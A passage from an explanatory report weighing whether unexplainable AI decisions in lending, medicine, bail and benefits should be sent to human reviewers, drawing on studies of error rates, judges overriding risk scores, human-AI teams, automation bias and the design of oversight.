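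The bank can still check parts of the decision, such as whether the debts on her file are hers. Medical outputs are often easier to check, since a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer even if nobody knows why the model flagged it.

### What the public prefers

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants generally thought it important that AI decisions be explainable, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. They rated explainability as almost as important for a model that was 90% accurate as for one that was 60% accurate.

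When participants had to trade explanation against accuracy, however, they leaned towards accuracy. They favoured it slightly more when the stakes were high, although this effect was tiny in the largest study. Participants answered on a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable AI that was not accurate at all. Few people would want the second, so the answers do not show how much accuracy people would give up for a useful explanation. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

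Two British citizens' juries considered a more realistic choice. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they chose between a system that was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, one that matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and one that beat the experts and gave no explanation. They voted as follows:

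| Use of AI | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors seem to have cared less about explanations for scarce treatments than Babic and colleagues did, who wanted an interpretable model for allocating dialysis machines. One group in Coventry compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." The person who gets the kidney can accept that more easily than someone still waiting.

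Thirty-six people are too few to represent the country, and the juries disagreed about recruitment. The Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the partial explanation. The juries met in 2019, and the seven studies also predate ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed since.

Jurors who favoured explanations thought people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that staff could more easily spot and correct bias. The juries did not consider lending, but a refused borrower is more like a rejected job applicant than a stroke patient, because she will probably apply again.

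## What overriding an accurate model costs

Most of the jurors accepted an unexplained stroke diagnosis because the system made fewer mistakes than the experts. A hospital that followed the rule would still ask the experts to decide, and they would misdiagnose some patients whom the system would have diagnosed correctly. The net number of extra mistakes depends on the error rates of the experts and the system.

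### The error condition

Suppose a bank flags *n* outputs as unexplainable and passes those applications to loan officers, who decide them afresh. If the officers get a share *h* of them wrong and the model would have got a share *m* wrong, the rule adds this many errors:

$$\text{extra errors} = n\,(h - m)$$

Suppose the bank flags 3,000 of 10,000 decisions for review. On the flagged applications, the model is wrong 5% of the time and the officers 9%. The model would make 150 mistakes and the officers would make 270, so the rule would cause 120 extra errors. The rule would reduce errors only if the model were wrong on more than 9% of the flagged applications.

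Both rates have to come from the flagged applications. A bank is more likely to know how often its model is wrong overall, and the model could be much worse on unexplained outputs. Suppose that 5% is the overall rate, so the model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. For the officers to break even, 270 of those mistakes would have to be among the 3,000 flagged applications. That leaves 230 among the other 7,000, a rate of 3.3%, so the model would have to be wrong almost three times as often on the flagged applications as on the rest. Even that might not be enough, because an application that is hard for the model may be hard for an officer too. If the officers were wrong on 14% of the flagged applications, the model would have to be wrong on more than 14% of them before the rule helped.

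The formula counts every mistake equally, but a bank that wrongly refuses someone loses some interest, while a bank that wrongly approves someone can lose most of the loan. Let *c*<sub>R</sub> be the cost of a wrong refusal, *c*<sub>A</sub> the cost of a wrong approval and *r* the cost of reviewing one application. If *h* and *m* are split in the same way into wrong refusals and wrong approvals, the rule changes the total cost by

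$$n\,\bigl[\,c_R\,(h_R - m_R) + c_A\,(h_A - m_A) + r\,\bigr]$$

Requiring human review is worthwhile only if it reduces the harm from wrong decisions by enough to justify the cost of the reviews. Suppose loan officers get 9% of applications wrong, with 3% wrongly refused and 6% wrongly approved, while the model gets 5% wrong, with 4% wrongly refused and 1% wrongly approved. Over 3,000 applications, the officers would wrongly refuse 30 fewer people than the model but wrongly approve 150 more. Even if reviews were free, the rule would be worthwhile only if a wrong refusal was more than five times as bad as a wrong approval. A bank is unlikely to think it is, though a refused applicant might.

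If each mistake cost $1,000 and each review $25, the officers would have to be 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the model to cover the cost of their time. Reviews would then save money only if the model were wrong on more than 11.5% of the flagged applications.

People who want the rule mainly so that decisions come with reasons could accept some extra errors. In the first example, 3,000 applicants get an officer they can ask for reasons, and there is one extra mistake for every 25 of them. That might be worth it if the officers gave their real reasons, but an officer who has seen the model's answer may not be able to give them.

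### Whether unexplained outputs are wrong more often

The rule would work better if a missing explanation were a good indicator that the model had made a mistake. Researchers have compared the quality of explanations with the correctness of outputs, though mostly in tasks very different from lending or medicine.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested five openly available language models on maths problems and on questions that take several steps to answer. They used another language model to identify which steps of the written reasoning logically supported the answer, and rated an answer as less faithful the more it depended on the rest of the reasoning. The models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. But these answers were not consistently more likely to be wrong. For the largest model, wrong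 answers were slightly more faithful than right ones on both sets of maths problems, and less faithful on the other questions.

The results also depend on the model and the prompt. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) looked at a task in which a model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. Post-hoc explanations from separate methods were about equally good whether the model was right or wrong. When the models explained themselves, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 gave much more faithful explanations for its correct answers than for its wrong ones, but ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA 3.1 showed almost no difference. Claude's gap shrank from about 0.47 to 0.09 on the paper's measure when the prompt included a few worked examples. A bank that treated unfaithful explanations as a warning of error could therefore lose that warning by adding examples to its prompt.

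*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), an earlier comparison between models, found the opposite pattern, in which more accurate models appeared to give less faithful written reasoning. The paper questioned the measure of faithfulness rather than concluding that better models give worse reasons. But a regulator who had used that measure to trigger human review would have sent reviewers the outputs of the most accurate models.

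Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose a system very close to the rule. It withholds any prediction whose explanation scores below a cut-off, however confident the model is, and leaves the decision to a person. They trained a filter to predict which explanations people would find poor. In one test, people who knew football rated the explanations for a model's estimates of whether a shot would score. Given one good explanation and one poor one, the filter ranked the good one higher 64% of the time. Ranking by the model's own confidence did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so low confidence did not identify the poorly explained predictions. Stradiotti and colleagues did not design their filter to catch wrong predictions, and suggest adding a second filter for that.

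None of this research compares the error rates of people and models on unexplained high-stakes decisions, so it cannot show that the rule fails. But it gives a bank little reason to expect that its unexplained outputs are wrong three times as often as its explained ones. The asthma pattern gives no such reason either. Nobody could explain the neural network's prediction for any pneumonia patient, so the lack of an explanation could not have helped doctors pick out the patients with asthma for a second look.

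### Withholding is also a decision

The error condition assumes that a person decides immediately. When nobody is available, withholding the AI's output leaves the default outcome in place, which can be a worse mistake than using the output.

Take the algorithm described earlier that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. If it raises an unexplained alarm at night and the hospital withholds the alarm until a specialist arrives in the morning, the baby goes several hours without antibiotics. Suppose that the alarm is right with probability *p*, that the delay does harm *d* to an infected baby, and that unnecessary antibiotics do harm *s* to a healthy one. Withholding the alarm is better only if

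$$(1-p)\,s > p\,d$$

If the alarm is right 95% of the time, withholding treatment is better only if unnecessary treatment is more than 19 times as harmful as the delay. If the alarm is right only 20% of the time, withholding is better if unnecessary treatment is more than a quarter as harmful as the delay. The hospital needs to know how often the alarm is right, but knowing why it went off matters only if that changes the estimate.

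Delays also grow with the number of flagged cases. If a benefits office sends 3,000 unexplained approvals to ten officials who can each review 20 a day, the last claimants wait 15 working days for their money. If the model is right 95% of the time, 2,850 of the 3,000 claimants were entitled to it. If the outputs were recommendations to stop payments, the delay would not harm claimants, but the office would lose a few weeks' payments to people who were not entitled to them. A benefits office could therefore limit the harm from delay by reviewing unexplained decisions only when they go against the claimant.

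Emergency braking leaves no time for a person to review the decision. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres every second, so if the system gave the driver two seconds to confirm that it should brake, the car would travel about 56 metres in that time. Either failing to brake or braking for no reason can kill someone. People can still intervene, but they have to do it before the car is on the road, by testing the system and deciding whether to install it.

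### Judges who overrode a risk score

The error condition is hard to apply to loans or bail because nobody learns what refused borrowers or detained defendants would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025).

One study covered 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. The law required these judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. The judges could override the recommendation, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release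 and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about risk affects accuracy. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 85% who had the lowest risk scores. For judge *j*, the measure is

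$$\Delta_j = M_j - A(R_j)$$

Here *R*<sub>j</sub> is the share of defendants the judge released, *M*<sub>j</sub> is the share of those released who later committed misconduct, and *A*(*R*<sub>j</sub>) is what that share would have been under the algorithm. A positive result means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

*A*(*R*<sub>j</sub>) is hard to find because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct. But the court's rota assigned cases almost at random within each shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have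 committed misconduct if released. They repeated this for defendants below each of several risk scores. Among the 84.5% whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 16% of them committed misconduct, the judge would be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

After adjusting for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain. On average, human discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. Counting only violent crimes, or weighting each offence by its cost to society, gave similar results, so the judges were not just focusing on the most serious risks.

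The study also gives an idea of what needless detention costs. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would have freed about 1,950 more people a year, and Angelova and colleagues valued the gain in earnings and government benefits at $58 million a year. However, with 17 more of every 100 defendants free, the number committing misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 per 100. The $58 million does not include the cost of this additional misconduct.

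The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10% exactly, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information it had, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. Experience, gender, race, politics and legal training made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

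The groups differed most in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted to cases in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. After hearing one, they released other defendants at a rate 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' release rates barely changed. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

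The better judges more often ordered drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker ones more often required money bail. The better judges may therefore have done better partly because they helped defendants stay out of trouble, which a model that only predicts misconduct cannot do.

This evidence applies only indirectly to the rule. The algorithm was a simple points score that the judges knew how to calculate, so a missing explanation was not why they overrode it. The judges also chose which recommendations to override, whereas under the rule they would have to decide every case that lacked an explanation. They might do better on those cases because they had no strong feelings about them, or worse because they had no special knowledge of them. If a court adopted the rule, it could choose its reviewers by their records, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted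 performance in the second half fairly well.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that is less favourable to the algorithm. Court staff used age and criminal record to calculate a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, for everyone arrested. The judge received the score and a recommendation in even-numbered cases and decided without them in odd-numbered ones. The judge could release people on a signed promise to return to court or demand cash bail.

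*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used 1,891 of these cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. Its main analysis counted a decision as wrong if it released someone on a signature who then committed a new crime, or required bail from someone who would not have committed one without it. New crimes were measured by new arrests.

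Nobody can observe needless bail directly, but random assignment lets researchers measure how the score changed it. Suppose 75 out of every 100 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge releases 60 of them with the score and 58 without it, 15 people face needless bail with the score and 17 without it. The researchers do not need to know the true number, because the difference is two as long as that number is the same in both groups.

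Showing the judge the score did not significantly change the number of errors. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still went against it in more than a quarter of cases.

The score never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the largest and smallest differences between the score and the judge that were consistent with the data. Still, the score alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did, and it was not clearly better at preventing new crimes. They then varied the weight given to each error, as in the extended error condition. The judge was preferable if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a crime. Below that ratio, neither was shown to be preferable, and the score was not shown to be better at any weighting they tried.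 They also gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model far weaker than today's, and it too was harsher than the judge.

These results come from interim data covering around 40% of the trial's cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Giving judges the score moved their decisions somewhat towards its recommendations, but had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. Their best guess is that the score was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail rarely changed behaviour. They estimate that bail would have made a difference to how only about 5% of the people arrested behaved.

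### Why the two studies differ

The mid-Atlantic city may have had a better algorithm. Its pretrial agency used a tool that was developed and tested on local defendants and updated several times. In Dane County, people with high risk scores for missing court dates missed only modestly more of them than people with low scores.

The studies also treated harshness differently. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm ranked defendants better than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, which were generally harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm that ranked people well but recommended bail too readily would do well in the first comparison and badly in the second. A court could fix this by changing the cut-off for recommending bail, without requiring human intervention or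 an explanation.

Judges in Dane County may also have known more about each case. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and which prosecutors almost never attended. The judge in Dane County had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or criminal history. That kind of information makes it easier to improve on a score.

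A court considering the rule cannot assume that its judges would do better or worse than its algorithm. It would have to compare the two on its own cases, at the same level of harshness, and pay particular attention to cases where nobody can explain the algorithm's decision.

### Whether interpretable models avoid the cost

Courts may not need a black box. Angelova and colleagues also tested a more sophisticated model that combined many decision trees, which would have reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points more than the points score. If a simple model is almost as accurate, an organisation can use it for every decision and never have to override an unexplained output.

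The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes in 2019. She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be faithful to a black box in every case, because if it were, people could use the explanation and would not need the black box. She also denied that accuracy usually requires complexity. Where the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age and number of previous convictions, she thought a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a complex one. People who can read a model can find and correct mistakes in it or in its data, which may make the final system more accurate.

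Replacing the black box with an interpretable model affects all 10,000 decisions instead of only the 3,000 flagged ones. If the interpretable model is wrong one percentage point more often, it causes 100 extra errors, compared with 120 when officers take over the flagged applications. Replacing the model causes fewer errors as long as the difference is below 1.2 points. It also saves the officers' time and gives every applicant a faithful reason.

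Studies comparing black boxes with interpretable models have had mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which black boxes were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from switching to interpretable models was limited. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. A decision tree with thousands of branches, for instance, is readable in principle, but no loan officer could follow it as a whole.

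More recent tests on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, show that the choice of interpretable model matters a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. The best black box was usually XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Here are its scores on four of the datasets, alongside those of three models that the paper counts as fully interpretable:

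| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

Logistic regression did almost as well as XGBoost on some datasets and very badly on others. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be interpretable, was within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets and 0.06 behind on CO. A bank that tried only logistic regression might conclude it needed a black box when another interpretable model would have done nearly as well.

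It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable method to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price, two methods usually performed best, and the dataset's characteristics helped predict the ranking. The paper found no such pattern when the task was to sort cases into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. Models built to be as simple as possible also took significantly longer to train.

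Some of the most accurate interpretable models are only partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapted a large neural network for tabular data so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of earlier cases, with weights that anyone can inspect. Its average accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original network. On 10,000 decisions, a loss of 0.2 percentage points would mean 20 more errors. A bank using this model could show a refused applicant which earlier borrowers counted most against her. But the network determines which borrowers resemble her, and the bank might not be able to tell her what she has in common with them.

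Rudin's argument is weakest for images and language, where the inputs mean little on their own. A model receives a chest X-ray as a long list of brightness values. Nobody could make sense of a rule that a patient is ill if one particular pixel is brighter than another, and the rule would fail if the patient stood slightly to the left. Words mean more than pixels do, but their meaning depends on the words around them. A simple model that counted phrases might lower an applicant's score for the phrase "missed a payment" even if her letter said she had never missed a payment. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that rule lists, decision trees and linear models often lose accuracy on complex tasks, while deep neural networks can find useful patterns in data with very many inputs.

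Hospitals can make part of an AI decision explainable. A neural network could measure the size and shape of a tumour on a scan, and a short list of rules could use the measurements to recommend treatment. The doctor could then explain how the measurements led to the recommendation, but not how the network made them. If the measurements looked wrong, a radiologist could measure the tumour again.

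## What people achieve when they review AI outputs

When a model refuses a loan without explanation, the loan officer has nothing definite to check, unlike a radiologist, who can measure a tumour. The officer may still be able to help the applicant, sometimes even when the model's assessment of her is correct.

### What a reviewer can add without reasons

A loan officer who doesn't know a model's reasons can catch its errors only by judging the application independently. This helps only if the officer gets some cases right that the model gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The majority was right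 and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored about 78%. Loan officers should know more about loans than these participants knew about their questions, so a bank might gain more from human review.

The officer can also add facts that are missing from the file the model used, such as the signed job contract mentioned earlier, but only if somebody asks the applicant for them.

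An officer can also show mercy when the model has made no mistake. Suppose an applicant missed several payments while caring for her dying father. The model may be right that people with records like hers often default, and the bank may still choose to lend to her. Similarly, a benefits office might write off a debt that a claimant really owes. But an organisation that wants its staff to have this discretion should give it to them whether or not it can explain the model's decision.

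Finally, human review gives the applicant a person who answers for the decision, though this is worth little if that person could not have changed it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in that position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame when a system fails, much as the front of a car takes the impact in a crash. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites Elish in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) and warns organisations not to use reviewers as scapegoats.

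### Whether people and AI do better together

Most experiments on people working with AI measure task performance, so they provide little evidence about mercy or accountability. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in human-in-the-loop review.

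They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of people with AI} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means that people with AI scored 2.3 points lower than the comparison. The main results were:

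| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In another task from the same experiment, identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Most of the bail judges described earlier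 were worse than a model at predicting misconduct. If a bank's officers are similarly worse than its model at predicting who will repay, they may also be bad at choosing which refusals to overturn.

Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. But the results varied widely between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that average accuracy can be the wrong measure, since it may be worth accepting more small errors if a reviewer prevents a few disastrous ones.

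Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a measure of AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, but the analysis cannot establish that this division caused the improvement.

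A trial with 50 doctors shows that people can fail to benefit from an AI system that outperforms them. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, and those who could not had a median of 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

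*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is more encouraging. People who worked with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The paper attributes this partly to people drawing information out of the AI and checking it for errors. A loan officer can do little of this with a credit model that outputs only "refuse".

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

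Reviewers who trust a system too readily may miss its errors, a problem known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but not how many mistakes radiologists make in practice, since real products may be wrong less often.

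If explanations exposed errors, reviewers who receive them should be better at resisting bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were 73.0% accurate without AI. Each then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also received explanations.

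One of the biased models, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the problem.

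| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the models were biased, clinicians did 2.3 points better with explanations than without them, a difference that could have been chance. The data are consistent with anything from a 7.2-point benefit to a 2.7-point harm, so heatmaps may help a little, but they would not have made up for the whole 11.3-point loss. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

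Explanations can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. The European Union paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw incorrect recommendations with simple explanations.

Newer research is mixed. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that language models helped less experienced doctors, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased outputs greatly reduced the benefit, and further analysis or step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Methods that highlight parts of an image often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions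 was less clear. Several studies had better results with explanations that showed similar cases or used medical concepts. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile.

*AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. People may not have caught more errors, though. If the AI is usually right and explanations make people follow it more often, their average accuracy will rise even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

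This weakens the case for treating unexplained outputs differently. The rule would have required a doctor to review a biased prediction that came without a heatmap, but might have let the same prediction through with one. If heatmaps make so little difference, both predictions need checking, and a doctor without a heatmap can check almost as well as a doctor with one.

### How blame affects reviewers

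A reviewer who spots a doubtful output may still approve it to avoid blame. Evidence of how much blame matters comes from Kentucky, where a points score rated each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct as low, moderate or high, and judges saw the rating. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the state did not change how it calculated risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that just before the law, 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail.

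Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, who received the new recommendation, with those just above it, who did not. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off. Release also became about 15 percentage points more common for people with only minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could have identified as low-risk without an algorithm.

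Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a visible mistake. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After the law took effect, a judge who released someone could share the blame with the legislature. Albright did not measure blame directly, but the results fit this account better than the idea that judges had learned something new about the defendants.

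A loan officer faces the same imbalance, since the bank can blame the officer for a default after an override but not for a wrong refusal that nobody discovers. Officers may therefore uphold refusals they doubt. The bank could counter this by telling officers to approve any application they see no good reason to refuse, and by accepting responsibility for the losses. The Kentucky study suggests that such an instruction would change decisions, but not that it would make them more accurate.

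Employers can influence reviewers in other ways too. The European Union paper describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some advised by an AI system designed to be fair and others by one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair system's advice than the other system's, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

### When review protects a bad system

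Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by legitimising algorithms that governments should not be using. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm. An agency can answer criticism of its system by pointing to the person who checks the results, even without evidence that this person catches errors.

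The rule could have this effect if a benefits office bought a system it cannot explain because it expected staff to review the outputs. If the system makes 100 mistakes a month and staff catch 30, claimants suffer 70 mistakes they would not have suffered without it, though they may also avoid some that staff used to make. Green's argument is weaker where the office would have used the system anyway, because the review then prevents 30 mistakes a month. The strictest version of the rule avoids the problem because the office never deploys the system.

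The EDPS reaches a similar view and says that human review cannot repair a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights. Its paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight:

- About the system: that it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people and systems together: that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, that reviewers have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, that reviewers have the means to override an output, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
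- About the reviewers: that they know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they have the right intentions.

Several of these failures can occur together. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In the Australian debt scheme described earlier, staff were supposed to check the notices, but they had targets that rewarded issuing as many as possible.

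### Designing better review

These failures show how badly organisations often run reviews, and better design could prevent some of them. To limit automation bias, an officer can judge the application before seeing the model's answer, then use that answer to reconsider. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often the AI led clinicians to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct answer. If clinicians corrected 45 mistakes in a month but changed 15 right answers to wrong ones, the AI produced a net gain of 30 correct decisions. A bank could run the same test on old loans whose outcomes it knows.

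Officers also need the authority to disagree, which means enough time, a working way to change the output and no penalty for changing it. Auditors can check how often officers change outputs, but the figures are hard to interpret. The European Union paper reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 95% of cases. A careless reviewer who rejected one output in twenty at random would agree just as often but would catch only 5% of the errors.

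Planting known errors can distinguish these reviewers. Airport security systems add pictures of fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage, then immediately show the screener whether they caught each one. A bank could insert made-up applications that the model appears to have refused because of someone else's debt. If an officer catches the error in 12 of 20, the bank could roughly estimate that the officer catches 60% of errors of that kind. It would learn little about subtler errors, such as the asthma pattern, because people can only plant errors they already know about.

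Planted errors also give reviewers something to find when real errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that people are especially likely to miss rare targets, so reviewing can become harder as the AI becomes more accurate. It also cites an analysis showing that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as accuracy improves. A reviewer who sees 40 files a day finds errors regularly if 1 output in 5 is wrong, but may go a week without finding one if the rate is 1 in 200.

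### Reviewing every flagged case or only on request

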